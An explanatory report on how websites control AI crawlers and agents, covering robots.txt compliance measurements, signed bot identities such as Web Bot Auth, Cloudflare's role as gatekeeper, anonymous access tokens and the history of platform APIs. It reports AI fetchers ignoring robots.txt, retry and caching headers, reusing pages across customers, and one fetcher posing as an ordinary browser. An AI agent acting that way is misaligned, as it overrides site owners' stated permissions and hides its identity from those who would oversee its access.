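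Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested what these rules achieve. They collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their university, Duke, in February and March 2025, and identified 130 bots by their self-reported names. On one busy site, they also experimented by changing the robots.txt file every two weeks. They started with the original file, which put only three minor areas off limits, then asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between requests, then asked most bots to stay within one section, and finally asked them to stay off the site entirely. The university exempted eight crawlers, including those of Google and Bing, from the two strictest versions.

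The researchers computed a score from 0 to 1 for each version. Under the delay rule, the score was the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Under the other two rules, it was the share of requests that went to permitted addresses. When the whole site was closed, the only permitted address was robots.txt itself. The table leaves out some bot types. SEO (search engine optimisation) crawlers collect data for companies that help sites rank higher, and headless browsers run without a visible window.

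| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| SEO crawlers | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Headless browsers | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Average of all types | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The average scores do fall, but the three scores are not on the same scale.

 

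A bot that visits rarely will leave 30 seconds between requests even if it has never read robots.txt. ChatGPT-User, for example, scored 0.91 under the delay rule, but it spaced its requests no better than before the rule existed.

The two AI types that matter most to publishers, assistants and data scrapers, don't fit the trend either. Both scored highest when the whole site was closed. During those two weeks in early 2025, OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, requested only robots.txt. A ban that left one section open didn't stop it, and it scored only 0.13, about the same as under the original file.

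A company's public promise to respect robots.txt did not reliably predict whether its bot would comply. The companies behind GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Applebot and the SEO crawler BrightEdge all made this promise. When the site was closed to bots, GPTBot and ClaudeBot each scored 1.00 for compliance, while Applebot scored 0.04 and BrightEdge scored 0.00. Many bots also check the file too rarely to notice a change. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week.

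The low score for headless browsers is weak evidence of how a well-known vendor's agent would behave. Many web agents do work through a browser that software controls, but the headless browser group consists mostly of scrapers that give no recognisable name. The experiment also covered a single site and relied on the names that bots gave. Kim and colleagues found signs that other programs were using the names of 18 bots, which would make some of those bots look worse than they are.

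### What AI services did in late 2026

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, avoided the problem of false names by getting AI services to visit test websites. They set up two sites with the same content, one behind Cloudflare and one that visitors reached directly, to rule out Cloudflare as the cause of a result. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they asked AI services questions about the sites' pages and recorded every request that arrived. They tested OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through the companies' developer interfaces, and ten consumer apps by hand. Google's developer tool read the pages too erratically for most of these tests.

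Each question came with a web address that contained a tag for one service, so any request for that address had to come from that service, whatever name it gave. The page held codes that nobody could guess, because the researchers generated them from the page's identifier and a secret key. A typical question asked for the code at a certain depth in the page. A correct answer proved that the service had read the page and, if the log showed no new request, that it had used a stored copy.

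| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the fetcher gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser's |
| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Network addresses used | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |
| Requests for robots.txt | None seen | Within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | None that could be traced |

Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt no more than a second before its first page request and cached the rules for about an hour. Of the ten consumer apps, only one clearly requested the file before the page. Five showed no such request, two gave unclear results and two never fetched the page.

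Both test sites had a robots.txt file that allowed every crawler on every path, so Chen and colleagues never saw a service break a rule. They saw no sign that OpenAI's or xAI's fetcher read the file, and they infer that neither company honours it. The inference is strong for OpenAI, whose fetcher identifies itself by name and whose policy also supports this conclusion. It is weaker for xAI because its fetcher poses as a browser. The researchers couldn't put a tag in the address of robots.txt, so they couldn't have told its request for that file from anyone else's. The results show that Anthropic's fetcher looks for a ban, but they don't prove that it obeys one.

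The researchers also tested Retry-After, a header that specifies how long a client should wait before trying an overloaded server again. They attached a ten-second wait to two kinds of temporary error, and no service waited and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after one error and gave up after the other. xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests. Anthropic's gave up after a single request, which ignores the header but adds no further load to the server.

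In every completed trial of the last set of tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. They largely ignored Cache-Control, the header that sets how long a client may reuse a copy. After a page changed, OpenAI's answers could stay out of date for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more. From 17 October, midway through the study, Anthropic fetched a page afresh each time if the header forbade storing it.

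Stored copies weaken robots.txt even when a fetcher checks it. If the hotel blocked Claude-User from its rates page, the fetcher would get the new rule within about an hour, but Claude might answer travellers' questions from an earlier copy for longer. Similarly, a publisher that charges per fetch would be paid once for a page whose stored copy serves many people.

### Browsing or crawling

OpenAI and Anthropic apply robots.txt differently to pages fetched at a user's request because they classify these fetches differently. OpenAI lets sites manage its training and search crawlers through robots.txt, but says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its actions. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity has a similar policy for its own user-initiated fetcher. Anthropic applies robots.txt to Claude-User as well, and tells site owners that they can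 use it to control which sites the fetcher reaches.

OpenAI hasn't always held this view. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes how the company removed ChatGPT-User from the bots covered by its robots.txt commitment. That helps explain why the fetcher respected a complete ban in early 2025 but didn't request the file in late 2026. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied had disallowed ChatGPT-User in robots.txt. Those same rules had little effect once OpenAI revised its documentation.

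There is a good case for calling such a fetch browsing. The 1994 text defines robots as programs that traverse many pages by following links, and a program that opens only the page a person asked about doesn't do that. *RFC 9309* describes crawlers as automated clients and, as Chen and colleagues point out, doesn't mention user-triggered fetches. Browsers have never consulted robots.txt. If a traveller may open the hotel's cancellation terms, it is hard to see why the hotel should be able to veto the software they use to read them. The same conclusion follows from Bandara and colleagues' principle that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents.

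One argument for calling an AI agent's page fetches crawling is that a person may ask one question, but the software decides which pages to open. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a single question set off 10 to 40 fetches. A later draft of *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* defines a robot without regard to how the program selects documents or how far apart it spaces its requests, so the definition could cover this kind of fetching. Another argument is that the site loses the visit. In a Pew Research Center study that Chen and colleagues mention, Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time.

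The strongest evidence that the fetchers in the 2026 tests resemble crawlers is their reuse of stored pages. A browser shows a page to the person who asked for it, without keeping it on a company's servers to answer other people's questions. The fetchers therefore seem closer to crawlers than OpenAI's wording suggests, even though a user's question starts each fetch.

Booking a room through an agent is much more like browsing, because the agent works in the traveller's own session, on pages the traveller would otherwise have opened, and the hotel gets a customer. Anthropic documents the two activities separately. Its robots.txt commitment covers three bots that gather or retrieve content, while a different page describes the hosted browsers in which Claude completes tasks. A site could reasonably want different rules for a fetcher that feeds a shared store and an agent that acts for one guest,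 but robots.txt can separate them only if they identify themselves by different names.

Kim and colleagues describe robots.txt as not legally binding, while Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a paper by Chang and others arguing that violations may have legal as well as ethical consequences. Both can be true, because a notice that is not binding by itself might still help to show that a site had refused permission. For agents that act inside a user's account, the legal argument depends less on robots.txt than on whose permission counts, which is the issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

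### New files and the same choice

Two newer proposals add to what a site can tell an AI system. The IETF's AI Preferences group, which began work in January 2025, is writing a common vocabulary for how AI systems may use a site's content. robots.txt governs whether a client fetches a page, and these preferences concern what its operator does with the page afterwards. A site could state them in robots.txt or in a header sent with each page. In the format that Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, give as an example, a site that welcomes search engines but not AI training would write:

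```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The group has struggled to agree on even this much. It expected to finish by September 2025, according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), but its final round of comments did not produce consensus. Notes from a later meeting of the IETF AIPREF Working Group describe it as "back to square one", with members debating several categories, including one for AI output. By March 2026, according to the working group's records, the chairs had decided to cut the contested terms and aim for a minimal version.

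The August 2026 draft has two categories, AI training and search, and search does not cover using pages to write summaries. Fetching a page to help a chatbot answer a question or an agent compare hotels falls under neither category. The draft gives the result for such uses as "unknown" and takes no position on what an AI company should do then. The group therefore left out the case on which OpenAI and Anthropic disagree.

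Keller and Thomson write that even for training, a company that receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. They intend the vocabulary for countries where stating a preference creates legal obligations and for countries where it doesn't. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, notes that the group doesn't try to identify crawlers or check whether they complied. Some companies may follow the signal anyway. Anthropic began recognising a "no AI training" preference based on the draft on 30 October 2026, before the group had finished it.

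llms.txt, which Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024, has a different purpose. It is a short guide for language models, with a description of the site and links to its most useful pages in a form that is easy to process. It neither grants nor refuses access, so an agent that ignores it breaks no rule.

Websites and AI vendors support llms.txt inconsistently. When Chen and colleagues looked for the file on 776 popular sites, 213 returned something at that address, but only 73 of those files met the study's conditions on size, access and format. None of the sites offered its homepage as Markdown, a simple text format, at the addresses that the proposal suggests. OpenAI's fetcher would have rejected such a page, because it refused every document that the researchers' servers labelled as Markdown.

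### Which conditions would hold for agents

robots.txt succeeded with search engines under conditions that were unusually favourable. The authors of the robots had written the rule themselves, and there were few enough of them to reach agreement on a mailing list. The large AI vendors are also few, and a policy change at one of them can alter the behaviour of millions of fetches. But anyone can run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, and its users take no part in any such agreement.

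Search engines also lost little by obeying robots.txt. A search engine that skips a page still has billions of others, and the person searching rarely notices the gap. But an agent that is asked to book a hotel room and skips the hotel's booking page has failed at its task, and its user may switch to an agent that doesn't. The vendor would be enforcing the hotel's wishes against its own paying customer. This seems to be the largest difference between search engines and agents, and a better file format wouldn't remove it.

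Sites and agent vendors still have some benefits to exchange. Hotels and shops want customers, so many will welcome agents that make purchases, and a vendor may follow their rules to keep that access. Anthropic warns sites that blocking Claude-User may make them less visible to its users. This resembles the older bargain in which sites let search engines crawl their pages in return for visibility. The bargain works less well for a news site whose readers get the answer without visiting, or for a cancellation page that a hotel would prefer customers not find.

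Finally, a site could usually recognise a search crawler, so an operator that broke the rules risked its reputation and its access, but an agent in the traveller's own browser looks to the site like the traveller. xAI's fetcher is an extreme example of automated traffic that is hard to tell from human visitors. Its requests came from about 1,260 networks, and in a sample of 100 that Chen and colleagues checked by hand, 62 came from internet or phone providers rather than hosting companies. A site can't easily block those addresses without also blocking people.

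Some publishers no longer rely on robots.txt and instead block AI crawlers at the server. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites blocked both ClaudeBot and another crawler under Anthropic's name. These blocks depended entirely on the User-Agent string, the text in which a client names itself, so a crawler could get past them by claiming to be Safari. Until sites can verify a client's identity, an agent vendor that identifies itself honestly is at a disadvantage.

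## Signed identities and network gatekeepers: who decides which agents get in

A hotel that wants to admit a well-known vendor's agent and keep out its imitators has usually had to rely on the name in the User-Agent string and the IP address that the request comes from. The name is free text, so an imitator can copy it. Legitimate agents also can't always use the field to identify themselves. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent running on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, may have to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

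Network addresses are harder to fake, but they are weak evidence of who is using them. Many agents run on servers that their vendors rent from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and may later assign them to someone else. A vendor can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from previous use. The vendor could also agree on a password with each site, which works for a few partners but not for the whole web.

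In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed that automated clients sign their requests instead. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google have developed the idea into Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that an IETF working group adopted in September 2026. By then Cloudflare had been accepting the signatures for more than a year.

### How an agent signs a request

A vendor first creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the vendor's signatures but not to make them. It publishes the public key in a directory, a short file at a fixed address on its own domain, such as `https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. It then uses the private key to sign the requests that its agents send.

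When the traveller's agent looks up room rates, it might send the hotel a request like the one below. The notes after each # explain the lines and wouldn't be part of a real request.

```
GET /book/rates HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example              # the site the agent is visiting
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome   # free text, as before
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
                                 # where to find the vendor's keys
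Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                                 # what the signature covers
    created=1796472000;          # 5 December 2026, 12:00:00 UTC
    expires=1796472060;          # one minute later
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";         # fingerprint of the public key
    tag="web-bot-auth"           # the purpose of the signature
Signature: sig1=:k3VtQ9...:      # the signature itself
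```

Web Bot Auth uses the three headers whose names begin with "Signature". In this example, the vendor has signed the hotel's domain (`@authority`), the address in `Signature-Agent` and the details in `Signature-Input`. It hasn't signed the User-Agent string, the path of the page, or any data the agent might send.

To check the signature, the hotel's server fetches the vendor's directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`. It then reconstructs the text the vendor should have signed and tests the signature against it. A network intermediary in front of the hotel's server can do this for it. An impostor can copy `https://agent.example` into its own request, but it can't produce a signature that matches a key in that directory.

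The server has to store each key with the address where it found it. If it stored only the keys, an impostor could get the server to fetch a key from the impostor's own site, then use that key to sign a request that named the vendor's directory. The hotel would blame the vendor, which would have no way to detect the trick.

The hotel gets a verified address that it can log, slow down or block, much as it does with IP addresses now. The vendor can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the directory's address stays the same.

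Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before. A signature that covers only the hotel's domain is valid for any request to that domain. Someone who copied it from the rate search could attach it to a booking request, although they would still need the traveller's login to book in the traveller's name. A vendor can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the path and a digest of the data. Most automated traffic only fetches pages, so the draft leaves these optional, which is a reasonable choice for crawlers but a weak one for agents that spend money.

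Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals a private key, the vendor can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Each site keeps accepting the stolen key until its copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's sample directory. Short expiry times on signatures don't solve this problem, because the thief can sign new requests.

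### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the vendor's directory signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. When Browserbase, which rents out browsers for AI agents, adopted the system, however, it expected to "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents in a cryptographically secure way", and compared the signature to a passport.

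Cryptography can't establish good intentions, and a vendor can in effect issue its own signed identity. If its directory gets a bad reputation, the vendor can abandon it and set up another on a new domain. Reyzelman (2026) makes the same complaint in *Intent, Not Identity* about the identity systems now being built, which will identify an agent to a site without showing whether the site should let it in.

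A signature doesn't show that the user consented. A request can carry several signatures, for example from the vendor and the company that hosts the browser, and a vendor can add a signed statement of what the agent intends to do. But as Bandara and colleagues concede, an operator can sign a false statement. A hotel would know which service sent a booking, but not whether the traveller had asked for it.

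A signature can identify a service that many companies share. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which hosts agents for other companies, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though it plans to give customers their own keys. Google signs only some of its own agent's requests, so a site can't assume that an unsigned request under Google's name is fake. Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses.

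Under the draft, a site may ask an unsigned visitor for a signature or turn it away, but Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is not evidence that the visitor is automated, human or hiding anything. Sites and intermediaries may still treat it as evidence.

### The lists built on top of the protocol

Anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking permission, but a key doesn't guarantee entry to a site. The site has to decide which of the many possible addresses to trust, and many sites leave much of that work to a network intermediary.

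Cloudflare keeps two lists of automated visitors. Its verified bots mostly do a single job for the company that runs them, as GPTBot does for OpenAI. Its signed agents, added as a category in August 2025, take instructions from individual users. Lee names the first four in *The age of agents*: ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. An operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, signs its traffic and agrees to follow Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare publishes the lists along with each agent's traffic patterns, so outsiders can at least see which bots and agents it has accepted.

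The Web Bot Auth draft requires no prior relationship between an agent and a site, but Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. Cloudflare says more than 20% of the web is behind its network, so a developer whose agent has to work on ordinary websites can hardly avoid dealing with the company.

Cloudflare also chooses the default settings. According to TinyFish, an agent vendor, Cloudflare sorts AI traffic into search, training and agents acting in real time for a person. Cloudflare set a change for 15 September 2026 that would block agents and training crawlers, but not search crawlers, on pages with ads. It would apply to new domains and to existing free customers who hadn't adjusted their settings. Site owners can override each of these choices. Our hotel shows no ads, so the change wouldn't affect it, but a travel guide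 funded by ads would block the traveller's agent by default.

On the same date, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation for crawlers that serve more than one purpose. The designation lets a site stay visible in search while refusing AI training. Cloudflare established the model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, companies large enough to negotiate what a category means, while small developers apply under the resulting definitions.

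Once a site can identify an automated visitor, it can also charge for access. Cloudflare started pay per crawl as a private trial in July 2025, on the same day it began accepting signatures for verified bots. A participating site can answer a crawler with the web's little-used status code 402, "Payment Required", instead of the page. Rijo notes that the timing was deliberate, since a site can't bill a crawler without knowing whose it is.

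Cloudflare has added wallets and an identity service for agents that buy things. Fortune (2026) reports that users fund a wallet by bank transfer, and the money is converted into stablecoins, a digital currency tied to the dollar. They can then let an agent spend from the wallet, with optional safeguards. They can also get a permanent web address to assign to their agents as an identity, under a pseudonym if they prefer. Cloudflare argues that merchants need these identities because one person can run dozens of agents, which makes it hard to offer "one free week per customer". Visa and Mastercard have used Web Bot Auth to build their own schemes for agent purchases. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* says that merchants in these schemes also rely on networks like Cloudflare to check the signatures.

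A traveller's agent could therefore run in a browser that Cloudflare hosts, carry a Cloudflare identity, pay from a Cloudflare wallet and visit a hotel website that Cloudflare protects. Each service is optional, and Cloudflare gives its own browsers a score that marks them as automated, so they aren't hidden from its customers' defences. But a rival agent vendor would have to ask Cloudflare, a competitor, for admission.

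### Identifying the person behind a shared agent

Suppose a thousand of a hotel's guests use the same vendor's agent, and one of them tries stolen passwords on the hotel's login page. All thousand guests' requests arrive under the same signature, so if the hotel blocks the vendor, it loses the other 999 customers.

*Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, which Bryan Becker wrote for Cloudflare in November 2026, centres on a complaint that Rijo (2026) summarises in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Sites could once refuse traffic from an intermediary such as a VPN and ask people to switch it off, but they can't do that if most of their visitors come through agents. Becker wants sites to be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user as if that person had visited directly. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take the idea to standards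 bodies, but hasn't named the members.

Cloudflare's immediate answer is the Hashed User ID. In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Lee explains that Cloudflare uses cryptography to turn the username someone enters on a site's login page into a code. The same username on the same site always gives the same code, so the hotel can follow one account's activity through a shared agent and block only that account. The code is different on every domain, so another hotel can't match it to its own guests. Lee says Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself.

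The hotel already knows who its guests are, so the identifier adds little to what it can learn about them, but it lets the hotel connect a guest to particular requests before they reach its own systems. At launch, Cloudflare offered the feature only to enterprise customers with its bot management service, which leaves out most small hotels. The feature also depends on a login, and someone who logs in with a stolen password gets the same code as the real guest. This is a serious limitation, given Lee's figure that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials.

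Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant for sites that don't know the visitor. Cloudflare announced the project in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) describes PACT as a way to show that a visitor is a human or an authorised bot, replacing CAPTCHAs and forced logins. Cloudflare had written in April that "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and the project is based on the same idea, that sites care more about how visitors behave than about whether they are human.

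Tarre (2026) explains in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* that a site with an established relationship to a user would issue anonymous tokens, which the browser would present to other sites. Suppose the traveller has bought from an online shop for years. The traveller's browser would create a random token, disguise it mathematically and send it to the shop, which would sign it without seeing what it was signing. The browser would then remove the disguise, and the shop's signature would remain valid. Cryptographers call this a blind signature. When the traveller or their agent showed the token to the hotel, the hotel could check that the shop had vouched for someone, but the two couldn't work out whom even if they compared records.

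| Method | What the visited site learns | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which service signed the request | An intermediary that checks signatures sees which services visit the sites behind it |
| Hashed User ID | Which account on that site a request belongs to | Cloudflare handles the username at login; other sites can't match the code |
| PACT, as announced | That some issuer has vouched for the visitor | The issuer knows its own user but can't see where they present the token |

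The hotel can't learn from any of the three methods whether the traveller approved a particular booking, and the traveller learns nothing new from them about what the agent did.

### The case against a gatekeeper

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the protocol but objects to what Cloudflare has built on it. It calls signatures "the right move" for accountable machine traffic, but complains that the Cloudflare programme that makes them widely trusted is "centralized and curated". A developer who fully follows the open standard may still need Cloudflare's approval.

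rud.is (2026), a blog whose author does internet-wide measurement, makes a similar argument about PACT: "The cryptography is sound; the governance model doesn't exist yet". Nobody had decided who could issue tokens. The blog compares the project to Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 proposal to let sites check whether a visitor's software was trustworthy. Chrome's developers shelved that plan after critics showed that it would let platform companies decide which software could use the web. PACT would vouch for people rather than software, but a small group could again decide who counts as legitimate.

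The same post describes a "ratchet". At first, a token only saves its holder from solving a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry one, each site has reason to be a little more suspicious of those who don't, until visitors without tokens mostly can't get in. No site has to intend this result, and there is no single decision to reverse. Visitors with no issuer to vouch for them would suffer first, including archives, security researchers, small browsers and users of Tor, the anonymity network.

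This is a prediction about a system that doesn't exist yet, and browser makers might prevent it. But it is plausible because it only requires each site to be ordinarily cautious. There is also technical pressure in the same direction, because tokens that work on any site are worth stealing or selling, and the obvious way to limit the trade is to issue them only to approved hardware. That would bring back much of what people disliked about the 2023 plan. rud.is would accept a version with many independent issuers, a right of appeal and a guarantee that sites never penalise visitors without tokens.

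Web Bot Auth raises a different privacy problem, which is that it reduces anonymity. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and advise that a key represent a company or a role rather than a person. That is easy for a large vendor, whose millions of users share its signature, but not possible for someone who runs OpenClaw at home under their own domain. Every site they visit would see the same personal domain, so signing would make them easier to track than users of a big company's agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identification means for the people behind agents. For those who run their own, it may mean having a permanent identifier.

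One attempt to avoid the choice is a rival proposal, IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), which would let bots authenticate without naming themselves, although it carries a warning that it hasn't had much security analysis. Cloudflare has argued that a way of limiting traffic can be at most two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, according to the summary in sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). Web Bot Auth gives up anonymity. PACT is presented as both anonymous and accountable, so by Cloudflare's own reasoning it would have to give up some decentralisation, which is what PACT's critics fear.

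Supporters have three main replies. The first is that site owners set the policy. Galilee and colleagues present Web Bot Auth as a way for publishers to decide whom they welcome, and being able to tell agents apart does give a site more choice. But this reply is weaker for owners who never change the defaults, and few small businesses have an opinion on every agent in Cloudflare's directory.

Another reply is that anyone can publish keys or a list. In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed a simple format for such lists, hoping for an "open ecosystem of curators that website operators can trust". PPC Land reports that a site can import several lists, and that Cloudflare released sample code for doing so on a site's own server. This is the best answer to the charge of central control, because it would let a hotel association or a civil-society group vouch for small developers. But it works only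 if sites use lists other than Cloudflare's, and a hotel that already pays Cloudflare to filter its traffic has little reason to maintain one.

The last reply is that without signatures, sites would still block agents, but more crudely. Browserbase complains that useful agents run into defences that sites built against abuse, but bots do put sites under pressure. Tech Policy Press cites a sports site that reportedly had 13 million AI-bot visits a month and got 600 human users in return. Without signatures, a site in that position would probably block whole cloud providers, which would hurt small developers more than a form does. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, also grants that Cloudflare's services make the internet safer. This argument supports signatures, but it would hold just as well if no single company's list mattered so much.

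### Refusing an agent, and getting in without a signature

With signatures, the hotel can refuse one vendor's agent without refusing its rivals. Cloudflare can do the same for many sites at once, through its lists and default settings. But neither can use this power equally against every vendor. In a post on UK competition policy, Cloudflare argues that publishers can't block Googlebot without disappearing from Google's search results, so they have to let Google use their pages in its AI answers too. Being able to identify an agent is of little use to a publisher that can't risk blocking it. Signatures give sites the most power over new and small vendors, whose agents they can block without losing anything.

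Signed identities also change who can oversee agents. The hotel sees which service is visiting and may be able to follow a single account. Cloudflare sees the same service across a large part of the web, so it can notice patterns of abuse that no single hotel would. The traveller gains the least. If their agent can't get in, they may not learn whether the hotel, a default setting or a missing registration blocked it.

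For now, an agent in the traveller's own browser can avoid most of this by sending no signature, because a hotel that blocked all unsigned requests would also block its human guests. Honest vendors therefore remain at a disadvantage even with signatures, because they are still the easiest to block. Becker's position paper mainly concerns agents that vendors host remotely, and treats local ones such as OpenClaw separately.

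PACT could change that if browsers supplied tokens for ordinary visitors. A hotel could then be suspicious of anyone without a token and lose few human guests. An agent built into Chrome might be able to use the traveller's tokens, but one running in a small browser, or in none, might have no way to get any. Whether an agent could get around a site's refusal would then depend on browser makers and token issuers.

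## What platform APIs show about access that can be withdrawn

A hotel that offers tools to agents in effect owns an API, as does any company that runs an MCP server. Web companies have offered APIs to outside developers for about twenty years, and several have cut off or priced out software that many people relied on. Their histories are the best available evidence of what could happen once agents depend on interfaces that someone else can close.

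### How an API owner controls outside software

Suppose a developer registers an app that books rooms through a hotel group's API. The developer receives a key, a secret code that identifies the app. When a traveller connects their account, the hotel group issues the app a token for that account. The app sends the token with each later request, so the hotel group can identify both the app and the traveller.

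The group can limit the token to certain data or actions. It can reject the app's requests above a set rate, or charge for them. It can forbid particular uses in its terms and review an app before letting the public install it. It can also revoke the app's key, which stops the app working for every traveller at once, whereas a traveller who revokes a token disconnects only one account.

The API terms of the workplace chat service Slack (2022) put most of these powers in one document. Slack could audit an app, change the API in ways that broke existing software, and end a developer's access without cause or notice. Developers couldn't use the API to compete with Slack, and Slack's total liability to them was $100.

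Developers accept such terms because platforms are usually generous at first. A young platform needs software that makes it more useful, so it offers free access. Developers then write code that works with only one API, and their users build up contacts, posts and habits on the platform. By the time the platform has its own apps and needs revenue, the outside apps may be costing it advertising sales, and their developers have no other platform to move their users to. The platform doesn't have to plan this, because it can revoke access from the start and its interests change as it grows.

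### Twitter, Facebook and Reddit

Independent developers made many of Twitter's early apps. Twitter bought one of them, Tweetie, in 2010 and turned it into its official iPhone app. In August 2012, Twitter announced new API rules that required every request to identify the app behind it and capped most types of request at 60 an hour per user. An app that reproduced Twitter's main functions needed permission to have more than 100,000 users, and apps already above that number could grow to at most twice their current size. The makers of Tweetbot priced their new Mac app at $20, partly because they could sell only a limited number of copies.

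In August 2018 Twitter shut down the service that delivered new posts to independent apps instantly. Its replacement cost $2,899 a month for up to 250 accounts, or about $11.60 per user, far more than any of the apps could charge. In January 2023, under Elon Musk, Twitter cut off the largest independent apps without warning. Days later it said it was enforcing long-standing rules, and only then changed its developer agreement to ban substitutes for its own apps.

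That spring Twitter ended general free access to its API. It charged $100 a month for a basic plan and $5,000 for a later middle tier, and Wired reported that plans for large users started at $42,000. Academics had used the free API to study disinformation, among other things. In November 2023, Reuters counted more than 100 studies that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed because of the new limits. These disruptions reduced outside oversight of the platform, which had also lost apps.

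Facebook had a much better reason to close part of its API. Until 2014, an app could ask a user for data about friends who had never installed the app. Around 270,000 people installed a personality quiz by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, and Facebook later estimated that data on up to 87 million people had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data on, but the API had allowed the quiz to collect it. In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data and gave existing apps a year to adapt. Removing that access earlier would have prevented most of the harm.

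Facebook also used the same API against a competitor. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off the feature that let Vine's users find their Facebook friends, and Mark Zuckerberg approved it by email. A British parliamentary committee published the exchange in 2018, along with other internal Facebook documents. The committee's chair concluded from the documents that Facebook had let some companies, including Airbnb and Netflix, keep fuller access to friends' data after 2015. Facebook replied that the documents came from a company suing it and gave a misleading picture.

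The US Federal Trade Commission tried to include Facebook's treatment of rival apps in an antitrust case. In 2021 a federal judge found that Facebook generally had no duty to deal with competitors, and that the specific refusals, mostly from 2013, were too old to challenge. So Facebook could lawfully have closed its API to protect privacy or simply to hurt a rival.

Reddit's API was free until 2023. That April, the company announced that it would charge large users, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit shouldn't give valuable data to AI companies for free. But the new price also applied to apps that people used to read Reddit. Christian Selig, who made Apollo, one of the most popular of these apps, calculated what he would owe at $0.24 per thousand requests. Apollo had made 7 billion requests in a month, which would cost about $1.7 million, or $20 million a year. The average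 user made 344 requests a day, which would cost Selig about $2.50 a month per user.

A subscription could have covered that amount, and a few apps survived by charging for one. Selig's difficulty was that Reddit gave the prices at the end of May and began charging on 1 July, when many Apollo users had already paid for a year. Apollo closed on 30 June. Thousands of Reddit communities went private in protest, but Reddit kept the prices. It did exempt non-commercial apps for people with disabilities, so it could distinguish between kinds of use when it chose to.

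### Bank accounts and the duty to open them

A bank has more reason to be cautious than a social network, because a careless app could expose a customer's savings. But budgeting and payment apps need account data, and for years many got it by asking for the customer's password, logging in as the customer and copying the data from the page. This practice, called screen scraping, is close to what some web agents do now.

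Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in January 2018, a bank must let a licensed firm read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer agrees. The bank can't insist on a contract first, which in practice prevents it from charging for access. Further rules from September 2019 let a bank build a separate interface for these firms, but it has to work as well as the one customers use. If it fails, the firms can use the customer interface instead, as long as they identify themselves. Regulators can exempt a bank from providing this fallback if its separate interface is good enough.

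These rules let the regulators that grant licences, rather than the banks, decide who gets access. The European Commission's 2023 review found that the quality of the interfaces still varied, and a hobbyist with an open-source agent wouldn't qualify. But a licensed firm doesn't have to negotiate with hundreds of banks, and no bank can refuse it access just because the two compete.

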